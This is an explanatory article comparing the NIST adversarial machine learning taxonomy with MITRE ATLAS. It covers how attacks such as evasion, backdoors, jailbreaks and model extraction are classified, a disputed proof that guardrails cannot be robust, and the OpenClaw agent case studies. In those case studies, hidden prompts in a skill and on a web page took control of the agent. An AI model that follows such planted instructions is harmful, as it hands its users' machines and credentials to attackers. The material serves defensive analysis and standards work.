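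MITRE cites losses of over $77 million from an attack on a face recognition system used by a foreign tax authority. The figure shows that deceiving an AI system can be profitable, but defenders cannot tell from it whether the criminals used a surrogate model or computed an adversarial input at all.

Public examples of malware can differ greatly from what criminals use. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 malware samples that used AI or AI branding, and found only 12 on customers' computers. Most of the others were research code, security tests or ordinary malware with AI branding. The study does not cover attacks on AI detectors, and its data on customers' computers end in June 2025, but collections of attacks on models could have the same bias towards demonstrations.

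The opposite bias is also possible. Researchers gain attention by publishing a successful attack, while criminals have reason to keep theirs secret and victims may never notice them. Even when investigators recover a malicious file, they may not be able to tell whether its author found the changes using gradients, trial and error or luck. For this reason, Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the claim in their title, and they call for forensic methods for identifying how someone made an adversarial example.

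## How the NIST taxonomy works

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks mainly by what the attacker wanted and what they could control, so people can use it to classify an attack even if nobody knows how the attacker devised it.

### From the 2019 draft to the 2026 draft

The first version of the taxonomy was a 2019 draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (IR 8269), by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues. One of its five authors worked at NIST and the other four at MITRE, which also publishes ATLAS. The draft arranged the field by attacks, defences and consequences. NIST never finalised it, and in March 2023 replaced it with a new draft, AI 100-2 E2023, which it finalised in January 2024.

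NIST's E2023 edition grouped attacks by three attacker goals and added a fourth for generative AI, according to Cisco, which employed two of the next edition's authors. NIST published that next edition, AI 100-2 E2025, in March 2025 with the index of attacks and a revised part on generative AI.

The draft of 9 November 2026 has a new number, SP 2400-102 E2026, and comments are due by 18 December. NIST says the draft focuses on attacks on agents and adds a second index for them. The 2025 edition had only a short section on agents, where Vassilev and colleagues described research on agent security as still in its early stages.

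NIST also now writes "super intelligence (SI)" where it used to write "AI". Apart from this change and the name of the report series, the abstract of the new draft by Vassilev and colleagues matches the 2025 abstract word for word. NIST therefore seems to have renamed the field rather than narrowed it to machines that outperform people. NIST's general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017, last modified 30 September 2026), has the new term in its title, but the description of its illustration still refers to "different areas of AI".

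### Five questions about an attack

Vassilev and colleagues first classify attacks by the type of system. Predictive AI sorts things or makes forecasts, as a malware detector does, while generative AI produces content such as text or images. They then classify attacks by life-cycle stage, training or deployment, which separates poisoning from evasion.

Third, the taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goal. An availability breakdown stops other people from using the system. An integrity violation makes the system produce the output the attacker wants, and a privacy compromise reveals information about the model or its data. For generative AI, the taxonomy also includes misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system, as a jailbreak does.

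The fourth question is what the attacker can control. For predictive AI, this may be the training data, the model, the source code or the inputs, or the attacker may only be able to submit queries. NIST lists "label limit" as a sixth capability, but it is a restriction, meaning that the attacker cannot choose the labels on the training data. For generative AI, the list includes control of resources the model will read, such as web pages or documents, which indirect prompt injection requires. The last question is how much the attacker knows, from white-box to black-box.

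Each attack class combines a goal with the capabilities needed to achieve it. For example, a backdoor attack trains a model to make an error whenever an input contains a hidden trigger. The attacker needs to control some of the training data to plant the trigger and some of the later inputs to use it.

### Placing an attack on a malware detector

Song and colleagues' attack on Windows malware detectors, which saw only whether the detector flagged a file, is a convenient example.

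| Level | Options | This attack |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive, generative | Predictive |
| Stage | Training, deployment | Deployment |
| Goal | Availability, integrity, privacy | Integrity (NISTAML.02) |
| Capability | The six listed for predictive AI | Control of inputs, and query access |
| Knowledge | White-box, gray-box, black-box | Black-box |
| Attack class | Classes that fit the answers above | Black-box evasion (NISTAML.025) |

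Within this class, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks that use the model's confidence scores from those that use only its final decision. This attack is of the second kind, but the index has no separate number for it.

Small differences in the facts change which entry applies. An attacker who knew the detector's parameters would be carrying out ordinary evasion (NISTAML.022). One who first copied the detector by collecting its outputs would also have committed model extraction (NISTAML.031), which NIST classes as a privacy attack. Submitting files in the hope that a security company would label them and train on them would be clean-label poisoning (NISTAML.012), because the company chooses the labels.

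The line between the two evasion entries is not clear, however. The text treats black-box evasion as a subsection of evasion, but the index lists the two at the same level. Two companies could therefore both follow the taxonomy and report the same incident under different numbers.

### What the index numbers mean

The 2025 index has 23 numbered attack classes, which appear in 36 places because many of them serve more than one goal. Prompt injection, NISTAML.018, appears under all four goals for generative AI. Model poisoning has three separate numbers, for availability, integrity and supply-chain attacks. The first digits of a number usually match a goal, but they are not a reliable guide to it.

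Jailbreaks have no number of their own and come under prompt injection. The taxonomy's lead author, Vassilev, mixed up the levels in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which refers to "Misuse Violations NISTAML.018", although the index number for misuse is NISTAML.04.

Two more numbers, NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017, label availability attacks in the text but are missing from the index. On the web page for the 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues, NIST notes a separate error on the first page of the index and plans to correct it in a later revision. These problems matter little to someone reading the text, but more to organisations that want to exchange incident reports by number, which is one of the purposes of the index.

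### Transfer between models

The 2025 edition has a short section on transfer but no index entry for it. Vassilev and colleagues list transfer among the methods for black-box settings, so an attack made on a surrogate might be classed as black-box evasion. But they define that class by an attacker who queries the target, and an attacker with a good surrogate may send the target nothing until the finished input is ready.

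The section gives no transfer rates. It attributes transfer to overlapping decision boundaries and to two factors that Demontis and colleagues identified: the target's vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. It also covers a technique for making altered images work despite changes of angle and viewpoint, which is a different problem because the model may stay the same.

Vassilev and colleagues write that universal suffixes transfer between language models, so an attacker can use an open model to prepare attacks on a closed one. They rely on 2023 experiments by Zou, Wang and colleagues. Suffixes transferred unreliably in later tests by Meade and colleagues, which is a reason to treat transfer as a possibility and not a general rule. Vassilev and colleagues also warn that a model used to screen requests may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects, which would be input transfer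 inside a single product.

### One heading for many kinds of data

The classification does not depend on the kind of data, so the altered panda and an altered piece of malware both count as evasion. Vassilev and colleagues discuss six kinds: images, text, audio, video, tables and cybersecurity data. They count both program files and network traffic as cybersecurity data, which they note in a footnote can take several forms.

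Most of the evasion methods that the NIST taxonomy describes in detail come from work on images, and it gives only a few sentences to the problems of altering a working program. The taxonomy also counts real-world attacks on face recognition as evasion. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition, some by people wearing masks or showing pictures of someone else. Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example as similar to the original input, but a photograph of another person is not a slightly altered version of the attacker's face.

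The index also has no way to record method transfer. Researchers used GCG both to jailbreak chatbots and to mislead Gmail's file identifier. The first use falls under prompt injection (NISTAML.018) and the second under evasion (NISTAML.022). A defender who looks up one entry can't tell from its number that the other is related, although the text on chatbots mentions the resemblance to attacks on predictive models.

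The bigger risk for defenders is assuming that defences carry over between model types as easily as the names of attacks do. Vassilev and colleagues report that two methods for removing poisoned training data, both developed on images, were ineffective against clean-label backdoor attacks on malware classifiers. They add that most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers and for triggers with a fixed pattern.

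### Mitigations and their limits

Mitigations have no numbers in the 2025 index. Most of them are in the text, after the attacks they are meant to stop, and a single list covers all forms of evasion. Vassilev and colleagues consider three kinds of defence against evasion to have held up:

- Adversarial training makes the model more resistant to altered inputs, but it is expensive and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary ones.
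- Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input and returns the most likely answer. It can guarantee that small changes will not alter the answer, but usually only for some inputs.
- Formal verification proves mathematically that a model resists certain changes. It is slow, does not yet scale well to large models and supports only some of the operations they use.

These guarantees are poorly suited to the malware detector in the example. Smoothing guarantees protection only against input changes up to a limited total size, but a malware author can add as much harmless content as the file format allows.

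Many other defences have failed. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that got past ten methods of detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated thirteen defences. They recommend that anyone who proposes a defence also try to break it, and they complain that a lack of reliable benchmarks makes results from different papers hard to compare. Cryptographers can often prove that a system is secure under stated conditions, but no such proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms, so developers adopt defences that seem to work.

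For prompt injection, NIST advises using several defences and assuming that some attacks will succeed. For example, a company might use separate models with different permissions, so that the one reading untrusted web pages cannot send emails. When the 2025 edition came out, Vassilev told Nextgov/FCW that attacks were more numerous and more powerful than the available mitigations (*NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks*, 2025).

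### The June 2026 proof

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by Vassilev that "no finite set of guardrails" is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". Guardrails are the rules, filters and other controls that restrict what an AI system will do. NIST concluded from the proof that companies should monitor and update their guardrails continuously. Vassilev published the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), which appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

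The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. In the preprint, Vassilev treats guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. Let Γ be the set of prompts that the policy blocks. If prompts can be any length, Γ is infinite, because a harmful prompt stays harmful when someone puts a harmless sentence in front of it. Now take a prompt x from Γ, a number n and the statement

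T(x): every program that outputs x is longer than n bits

Fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so T(x) is true for all but finitely many prompts in Γ.

Next, imagine a program that searches through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, in order of length. As soon as the checker accepts a proof of T(x) for some x, the program outputs that x and stops. Its length is about

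c + log₂ n

where c is the length of the fixed part and log₂ n is the number of bits needed to write down n. For a large enough n, this is less than n. If the program ever output a prompt x, then a program shorter than n bits would have produced x, and T(x) would be false even though the checker had accepted a proof of it. A sound checker cannot make that mistake, so the search never ends. It follows that the checker can't verify T(x) for any blocked prompt, although T(x) is true for infinitely many of them.

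The result is valid for what a checker can prove, but it does not establish NIST's claim about guardrails. T(x) concerns the length of the programs that can output a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A guardrail can block a prompt without knowing that length, and the policy already blocks the prompts used in the proof. Vassilev gives no further argument to get from the theorem to the claim that some prompts will evade any policy.

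Suppose a chatbot gives harmless answers to 100 approved questions and blocks every other prompt. The set of blocked prompts is infinite, so the theorem applies, yet no prompt can make the chatbot produce anything harmful. Few people would want such a chatbot. The hard part of building guardrails is stopping harmful requests while still answering most harmless ones, and the proof doesn't require the system to be useful.

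Vassilev gives a second version of the proof for real systems, which accept prompts of limited length. This version has the additional problem that T(x) can be false for every prompt. The search program has to include the guardrails to determine which prompts they block. If one of them is a language model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each, the program is at least 16 billion bits long, and n has to be larger still. But a prompt of a million tokens, at Vassilev's average of four characters per token, takes up only about 32 million bits. A program can output any such prompt by containing a copy of it, so T(x) is false for all of them. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker accepts no proof of T(x). But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot verify, and here T(x) is false.

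There is a case for continuous updating even without the proof. Vassilev points out that language is ambiguous, so a request to show how people break the encryption used by banks could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. The late-2025 agent competition adds experimental evidence, since participants were still finding successful attacks at a steady rate.

NIST's announcement recommends that companies employ red teams to look for new attacks before criminals find them, and update their guardrails against the attacks the teams discover. It also recommends limiting the damage from successful attacks and recovering quickly. The aim is to make new attacks cost more to find than attackers can afford. Experiments would have to show whether this is achievable, because the proof contains no costs or success rates.

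Vassilev adds that when hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually soon exploits the same weakness in another system. The announcement gives no figures for this claim. In the competitions, how often an attack worked on a second model depended heavily on that model.

### Legal status and use

Use of the taxonomy is voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues state that it creates no legal requirement and offers no defence under any law. They intend it to supply terms for other standards and for practical guides.

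The taxonomy is separate from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which sets out how an organisation should govern, map, measure and manage AI risks. The taxonomy takes its concepts of security, resilience and robustness from the framework, but it does not recommend how much risk to accept.

NIST's COSAiS guides already build on the taxonomy. The *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) describes a planned selection of security controls for organisations that use predictive AI to automate business processes. Its developers start by matching the attacks and mitigations in the 2025 taxonomy to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. They then identify the controls that an organisation should already have and adapt the selection to the particular use. The result should be more practical than the taxonomy because it would also tell a company which controls to put in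 place.

The OECD lists the 2025 edition of the taxonomy in its online database of AI policies (OECD, 2026). The listing makes the taxonomy easier for other governments to find but does not oblige them to use it.

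## How MITRE ATLAS works

MITRE ATLAS breaks an attack into the steps the attacker took, while the NIST taxonomy assigns it to a class. ATLAS has separate entries for copying a model, using the copy to alter an input, and fooling the original. It also has an entry for transfer between models, which has no number in NIST's index.

### What ATLAS takes from ATT&CK

According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, ATLAS began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and MITRE relaunched it under its present name in 2021. Microsoft and others helped build it. Its layout comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, which many security teams already use. Each column is a tactic, the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack. The column lists techniques for reaching that goal, some of which have more specific sub-techniques. Mitigations and case studies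 have separate entries that link to the relevant techniques.

| Kind of entry | Example | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | AI Attack Staging | AML.TA0001 |
| Technique | Craft Adversarial Data | AML.T0043 |
| Sub-technique | Black-Box Transfer | AML.T0043.002 |
| Mitigation | Adversarial Input Detection | AML.M0015 |
| Case study | Exposed OpenClaw control interfaces | AML.CS0048 |

MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (ATLAS), the data file behind the website, lists 16 tactics, 14 of which refer to a counterpart in ATT&CK. MITRE has rewritten these for AI, so Defense Evasion, for example, means avoiding AI-enabled security software such as malware detectors. The other two exist only in ATLAS. AI Model Access covers the attacker's access to the model, which can range from influence over the place where a camera collects its data to full knowledge of the model's internals.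 AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a surrogate model or altering an input.

MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) release notes also record 16 tactics, but MITRE had imported 14 of them directly from ATT&CK. The creation dates in the later file suggest that MITRE began replacing these with its own versions in January 2022. The total returned to 16 only in October 2025, when MITRE added Lateral Movement, which covers an attacker's progress from one part of an AI system to another.

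Links between individual ATT&CK and ATLAS techniques are much sparser than links between tactics. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) examines 333 ATT&CK techniques, and MITRE publishes an explicit ATLAS cross-reference for only 33 of them. The paper matches the rest by tactic and labels those matches as its own inferences. Cross-references can't cover every technique, because many attacks on ordinary computers have no AI equivalent. Still, the gaps leave a hospital that already tracks attacks in ATT&CK with only a rough guide to what to look up in ATLAS.

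The links to ATT&CK also need maintenance. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April describe how ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic. A month later, ATLAS still had Defense Evasion as a single tactic.

### Versions and counts

Published totals for ATLAS disagree, partly because the catalogue grows quickly and partly because some writers count sub-techniques as techniques.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
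|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | Not given | 15 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | About 69 | 35 | 57 |

The September 2025 figures come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and the November ones from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which takes them from MITRE's change log. MITRE (2026) lists 16 tactics and 101 techniques for the release of 27 May 2026. CyberDefenders counts about 170 techniques and sub-techniques, and EC-Council, a training organisation, gives the same figure but calls them all "techniques". MITRE now publishes a release every month, so a total is hard to interpret without its version number.

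### How ATLAS records transfer

MITRE calls a surrogate a proxy model. A transfer attack involves at least two techniques. In the first, *Create Proxy AI Model* (AML.T0005), the attacker obtains a proxy to "simulate complete access to the target model in a fully offline manner". Its three sub-techniques differ in where the proxy comes from. PromptRiskDB, which copies ATLAS records, lists the sub-techniques' maturity labels and some of the linked mitigations.

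| Sub-technique | Where the proxy comes from | Linked mitigations include | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts | Data, designs or models that resemble the target's | Limit Model Artifact Release; Limit Public Release of Information | Demonstrated |
| Train Proxy via Replication | The target's own answers to many queries | AI Telemetry Logging; Passive AI Output Obfuscation | Demonstrated |
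| Use Pre-Trained Model | An existing model, used as it is | Limit Public Release of Information | Feasible |

The attacker then alters an input, a technique MITRE calls *Craft Adversarial Data*. Its sub-techniques include White-Box Optimization, Black-Box Optimization and Manual Modification. In *Black-Box Transfer*, the attacker runs White-Box Optimization on one or more proxies and uses the result against the target. An attacker who can query the target may also check that the attack works and use the target's responses to improve the proxies.

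MITRE says that if the proxies are close enough to the target, an attack on them "will likely then work for the target model". That is reasonable for closely related models, but the entry includes no transfer rates and no way to judge closeness. Song and colleagues' altered malware transferred readily between two research detectors but rarely between those and commercial products. A security team that read only the ATLAS entry could not tell which result to expect for its own system.

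The definition is also narrower than transfer, because it requires White-Box Optimization. It excludes the competition attacks that people wrote against one model and organisers replayed on others. It also excludes Song and colleagues' altered files, because their system received only each detector's verdict. An analyst would have to record such cases under other entries, so a search for Black-Box Transfer would miss them.

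The experiments support the linked mitigations unevenly. Limiting the release of a model makes a good surrogate harder to build, but in the tests on Gmail's file identifier, an attacker with many surrogates could largely make up for not having the model. Obfuscating outputs means giving outsiders less detail, such as a verdict without a score. This would have made Proofpoint's spam filter harder to copy, but it does not stop an attack that needs only the verdict.

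Logging can reveal an attacker who sends the target thousands of queries, but not one who prepares the attack elsewhere using an off-the-shelf model. MITRE acknowledges in its description of AI Attack Staging that offline preparation is difficult to mitigate, so defenders must catch the finished input when it arrives. ATLAS links Black-Box Transfer to Adversarial Input Detection, a kind of defence that has a poor record according to the NIST taxonomy.

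Another MITRE catalogue, D3FEND, is meant to link attacks to specific defences through the files, processes and other digital objects that both involve. It includes Black-Box Transfer and the proxy entries but does not yet link them to any such object, so it lists no defences for them.

### The maturity label

In September 2025, MITRE added a field to each technique for the strength of the evidence behind it. MITRE defines three levels:

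- Feasible means that the technique has worked in research.
- Demonstrated means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized means that a real attacker has used it in an incident.

The label shows how much evidence there is that a technique has been used, not how dangerous or difficult it is. ATLAS labels searching journals and conference papers for information about a target "feasible", and searching preprint sites "demonstrated". Journals are no harder to read than preprints, so the difference presumably reflects which cases people have reported to MITRE.

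A technique can also have a higher label than its sub-techniques. Craft Adversarial Data is "realized", but its sub-technique Black-Box Transfer is only "demonstrated". One real attack with an input altered by hand would be enough to justify the higher label, so it does not mean that a criminal has used a surrogate.

The same caution applies to Adversarial AI Attack Implementations, the technique of obtaining ready-made attack code. Its "realized" label doesn't establish that criminals compute gradients, because the technique's description names three research libraries but also covers tools that were not designed to attack AI. The label is compatible with the finding by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no public record of a criminal using gradients.

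A technique that worked once can have the same level as one that works nearly every time, so a team deciding what to defend against first would still need success rates from another source.

### How an entry gets in

Anyone can propose a technique, a mitigation or a case study, and MITRE decides what to publish. For example, the security company Trend Micro submitted case study AML.CS0028, which traces how an attacker could tamper with the software supply chain to poison a model during development. Trend Micro described it as the first in ATLAS to cover an attack through cloud and container systems, and noted that MITRE had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020.

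MITRE worked with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, to catalogue attacks on agents. The September 2025 release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, including AI Agent Context Poisoning, in which the attacker plants false information in an agent's memory or conversation. MITRE also renamed LLM Plugin Compromise as AI Agent Tool Invocation, so older incident reports may use the earlier name.

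The largest organised effort is Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit 16 organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and five banks. They report that, in the phase ending in April 2026, the project helped to develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The whole catalogue gained about 58 techniques and sub-techniques and 24 case studies between September 2025 and May 2026. The periods may not match exactly, but the project probably accounts for much of the recent growth.

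Secure AI also introduced the monthly releases, simpler submission forms and a filter that shows techniques by maturity. Another part of the project recreates attacks so defenders can practise on them, beginning with prompt injection against a company's chatbot.

This process draws on people who run and defend AI systems, and it adds new attacks to the catalogue quickly. But what gets added depends on what contributors study and are willing to publish. Much of the recent material concerns agents and language models, where these companies are investing. A lack of new entries on, say, network intrusion detectors would not show that attacks on them had stopped.

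### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can act on a user's computer and accounts without constant supervision. Users reach it through messaging services such as WhatsApp and can extend it with add-ons called skills. On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published the project's first rapid response report, an investigation of four OpenClaw incidents from the previous 15 days. Researchers carried out all four incidents.

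The table pairs each incident with the ATLAS techniques that best fit its description.

| Case study | What the researchers found or demonstrated | Closest techniques |
|---|---|---|
| AML.CS0048, 25 January | Hundreds of control interfaces were open to the internet, exposing stored credentials and letting a stranger give the agent commands | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration; LLM Prompt Injection (direct); AI Agent Tool Invocation |
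| AML.CS0049, 26 January | A skill in the public marketplace contained a hidden prompt that led the agent to run an attacker's code | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software; LLM Prompt Injection |
| AML.CS0050, 1 February | A single click on a link could change the agent's settings and give an attacker control of the computer | User Execution: Malicious Link; Modify AI Agent Configuration; Escape to Host |
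| AML.CS0051, 3 February | Hidden instructions on a web page gave an attacker lasting remote control of the agent | LLM Prompt Injection (indirect); AI Agent Tool Invocation |

MITRE combined the incidents into a graph of attack paths and looked for recurring techniques. The common ones were direct and indirect prompt injection, AI Agent Tool Invocation, and Modify AI Agent Configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls them "chokepoint techniques". If several attacks pass through the same step, a defence at that step can disrupt all of them.

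The logic is sound, but four incidents are a small sample, and they reflect what a few researchers chose to examine in the first weeks after the agent drew wide attention. MITRE also proposes using frequency in the graph to find the most likely vulnerabilities, which would require some evidence that criminals choose the same paths as researchers.

MITRE gave defenders separate advice for each technique. It recommended guardrails against hidden instructions, along with a limit on which tools an agent may use after reading untrusted material. It also recommended logging, protecting the memory itself and separating the agent's components to defend against poisoned memory. It recommended narrower permissions for stolen credentials, and human approval for collecting, sending out or destroying data.

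Limits on tools and permissions are the most dependable part of this advice because they reduce the damage even when an injection succeeds. Guardrails only help if they detect the injection, and participants in the late-2025 agent competition found successful attacks on every model they tested.

The mitigation column reads "Still Under Investigation" for the three techniques that make up the one-click attack: Malicious Link, Modify AI Agent Configuration and Escape to Host. MITRE therefore had no mitigation for any of the attack's main steps, one of which it had also singled out as a common technique.

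MITRE also says that it discovered seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw". Its table of techniques does not mark which seven it means, and at least five of those listed date from the September 2025 release. MITRE also rates all the techniques as demonstrated or realized elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with calling any of them unique to one product. The investigation mostly adds evidence of how known techniques combine.

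The exposed interfaces and the one-click attack depend on OpenClaw's software and settings, so changing the language model behind the agent would probably not remove these weaknesses. The injections also depend on how the language model responds, and the investigation does not name the models involved. A defender cannot tell from it whether a different model would have followed the same hidden instructions.

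OpenClaw's community now maintains a draft *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, which uses ATLAS to organise threats to the agent and its marketplace. The community invites outsiders to report new threats.

### A living database and a periodic report

A 2020 exercise by Microsoft's security testers shows how the two catalogues divide up one attack. According to CyberDefenders, the testers targeted an internal model that decided whether to grant requests for cloud resources. They queried it until they could train a working copy, found inputs that the copy misjudged, and used those inputs to make the original approve requests it should have refused.

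| Step | In ATLAS | In the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Query the model | AI Model Inference API Access | Query access, a capability |
| Train a copy on its answers | Train Proxy via Replication (AML.T0005.001) | Model extraction (NISTAML.031) |
| Find inputs that fool the copy | Black-Box Transfer (AML.T0043.002) | Black-box evasion (NISTAML.025) |
| Use them on the original | Evade AI Model | Black-box evasion (NISTAML.025) |

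The ATLAS version is more useful to a security team, which can check whether it would notice each step. CyberDefenders says most teams do not record queries to their models, so they would miss the copying stage. NIST's version is more useful to someone choosing or designing a defence, because it groups attacks that break the same property and covers what research has established about protecting it.

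ATLAS comes somewhat closer to recording method transfer. Since October 2021, each technique's page has shown how attackers or researchers used it in the case studies. Someone defending a malware detector can therefore open a technique's page and find examples from quite different systems. But the examples appear together only if analysts gave them the same label.

Because ATLAS is also a set of data files, other software can build on it directly. MITRE publishes a tool for annotating the matrix and MITRE's code repositories include an AI agent that answers questions about it. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) converts the catalogue into rules for scoring risk. It starts from a set of pairs

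R ⊆ T × M

where T is the set of techniques and M the set of mitigations. A pair (t, m) belongs to R if ATLAS links mitigation m to technique t, as it links Adversarial Input Detection to Black-Box Transfer. When MITRE publishes a new release, a program can rebuild the rules from the new pairs.

Each pair shows that a mitigation is linked to a technique, but not how well the mitigation works. The mitigations are also too general for an auditor to check directly. The framework's designers therefore had to decide what evidence would show that a company had put each mitigation in place, how to turn that evidence into a strength score, and which mitigations were essential for each technique. ATLAS does not supply these judgements, which strongly affect the resulting risk level.

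A periodic report suits standards bodies and regulators, who need definitions to stay fixed while they write their own documents. NIST's planned selection of security controls, for example, can refer to the 2025 edition without the text changing. But periodic reports are slower to update. NIST took 20 months to follow that edition with a draft that focuses on agents, while MITRE published its OpenClaw investigation six days after the last of the four incidents. ATLAS entries may change by the following month, so anyone who cites them should name the release.

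ATLAS is not yet as developed as ATT&CK, the catalogue it copies. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks has 703 detection strategies and 1,770 analytics, which are methods of spotting an attack in a system's records. Sundar (2026), in *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function*, writes that MITRE's plans for 2026 include finding data sources, analytics and detections for attacks on AI, and adding ATLAS to Attack Flow, a tool for drawing an attack as a sequence of steps.

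## Audits and surveys of the catalogues

An attack catalogue can fail defenders by omitting an attack, or by describing it without changing what they do about it. Researchers have studied omissions much more than effects on practice, probably because comparing two lists is easier than comparing two companies' security.

### An audit of sixteen frameworks

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security and governance frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents work together. A framework scored 1 for a threat if it gave minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific mitigation. The table shows some of the results, with the approximate number of threats in brackets.

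| Framework | At least moderate guidance | Specific guidance |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% (126) | 14.5% (28) |
| US Defense Department generative AI toolkit | 62.2% (120) | 4.7% (9) |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, by two Amazon Web Services researchers | 62.2% (120) | 3.1% (6) |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% (102) | 9.8% (19) |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 48.7% (94) | Not given |

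OWASP, an international organisation that publishes guidance on software security, wrote the leading framework specifically for agents. ATLAS covered fewer threats than the top three but came second for specific guidance.

The list of threats has a weak basis. Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to derive about 1,700 possible threats from a long technical description of agent systems, and one NVIDIA-certified professional initially reviewed them. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the threats are plausible rather than confirmed, so the ATLAS result does not mean that ATLAS describes about half of the attacks that agents face. They also identify the scorers only as "we", so it is unclear how many people scored each framework and how often they agreed.

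The comparison also put both catalogues at a disadvantage. Nguyen and colleagues scored the spring 2025 release of ATLAS, which came before MITRE expanded its coverage of agents that September. The choice of threats disadvantaged NIST, because the prompts required the AI model to explain how each threat differed from those in existing publications, including NIST's 2025 taxonomy. Threats that the taxonomy already covered were therefore less likely to make the list.

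The 48.7% cannot be read as a score for the taxonomy alone. Its label refers to the AI Risk Management Framework, but the paper describes the framework and the taxonomy together and says the taxonomy covers the highest-scoring threats.

### Where the gaps in ATLAS were

The published averages show where most of the gaps are. ATLAS had the highest average of all 16 frameworks for trust exploitation, in which an attacker abuses the trust between agents, and tied for the highest for injection. It scored much lower on data leakage and on non-determinism, where a system can behave differently each time it runs.

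These four categories contain 109 threats, on which ATLAS averaged 1.532. The lowest possible average is 1, so ATLAS scored 58 points above the minimum:

109 × (1.532 − 1) ≈ 58

Its category averages show that 37 of those points came from trust exploitation and 8 from injection, which leaves 13 for the 68 threats in the other two categories. A threat with moderate guidance contributes at least one point, so ATLAS covered at most 13 of those 68 threats (19%). It must then have covered at least 89 of the 125 threats in trust exploitation and injection (71%).

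Some of this gap is expected, because ATLAS catalogues what attackers do, and non-determinism is not an attacker's action, though it makes a system harder to test. The low score on data leakage is a more serious criticism, since stealing data is a common aim of attacks.

The total also depends on how finely the list divides each subject. Non-determinism accounts for 34 of the 193 threats and injection for only 7, although participants in the late-2025 agent competition successfully attacked every model with injections. A framework that gave perfect guidance on injection but covered nothing else would score 3.6%.

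According to the paper's abstract, no framework covers a majority of the threats in any category. That cannot be correct, because a framework that covers 65.3% of all the threats must cover more than half of those in at least one category. The claim may misstate a different result, that no category's average across the 16 frameworks reached 1.6.

All 16 frameworks gave only minimal guidance on five of the threats. One of the five is "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", a catch-all category that no framework could address directly. Three others concern agents' specialised planning methods.

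### Searches for missing attacks

Other audits started from known attacks and looked for them in the catalogues. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, compared 11 main types of attack with ATLAS and the 2025 NIST taxonomy. The table lists the gaps it reported.

| Attack | Basic idea | ATLAS | NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Work out a hidden detail about a person in the training data | Missing | Under data reconstruction |
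| Property inference | Work out a general fact about the training data | Missing | Has its own entry |
| Prompt stealing | Work out the prompt behind a generated output | Missing | Under data extraction |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Train a model further so that it loses its safeguards | Missing | Missing |
| Rowhammer | Disturb a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells | Missing | Under model extraction |
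| Code injection | Get an AI system to run the attacker's code | Covered by two entries | Missing |

These gaps are as of mid-2025. Much of what MITRE has added to ATLAS since then concerns agents and language models, so gaps such as property inference and Rowhammer may still remain.

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems*, from December 2025, reports a wider search that combined the attack scenarios in ATLAS with 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. A language model wrote the search query, which found 4,820 papers, and AI agents extracted attacks from a random sample of 300. The researchers also examined code repositories for machine-learning software. They report 854 repositories, but their selection steps lead to 845.

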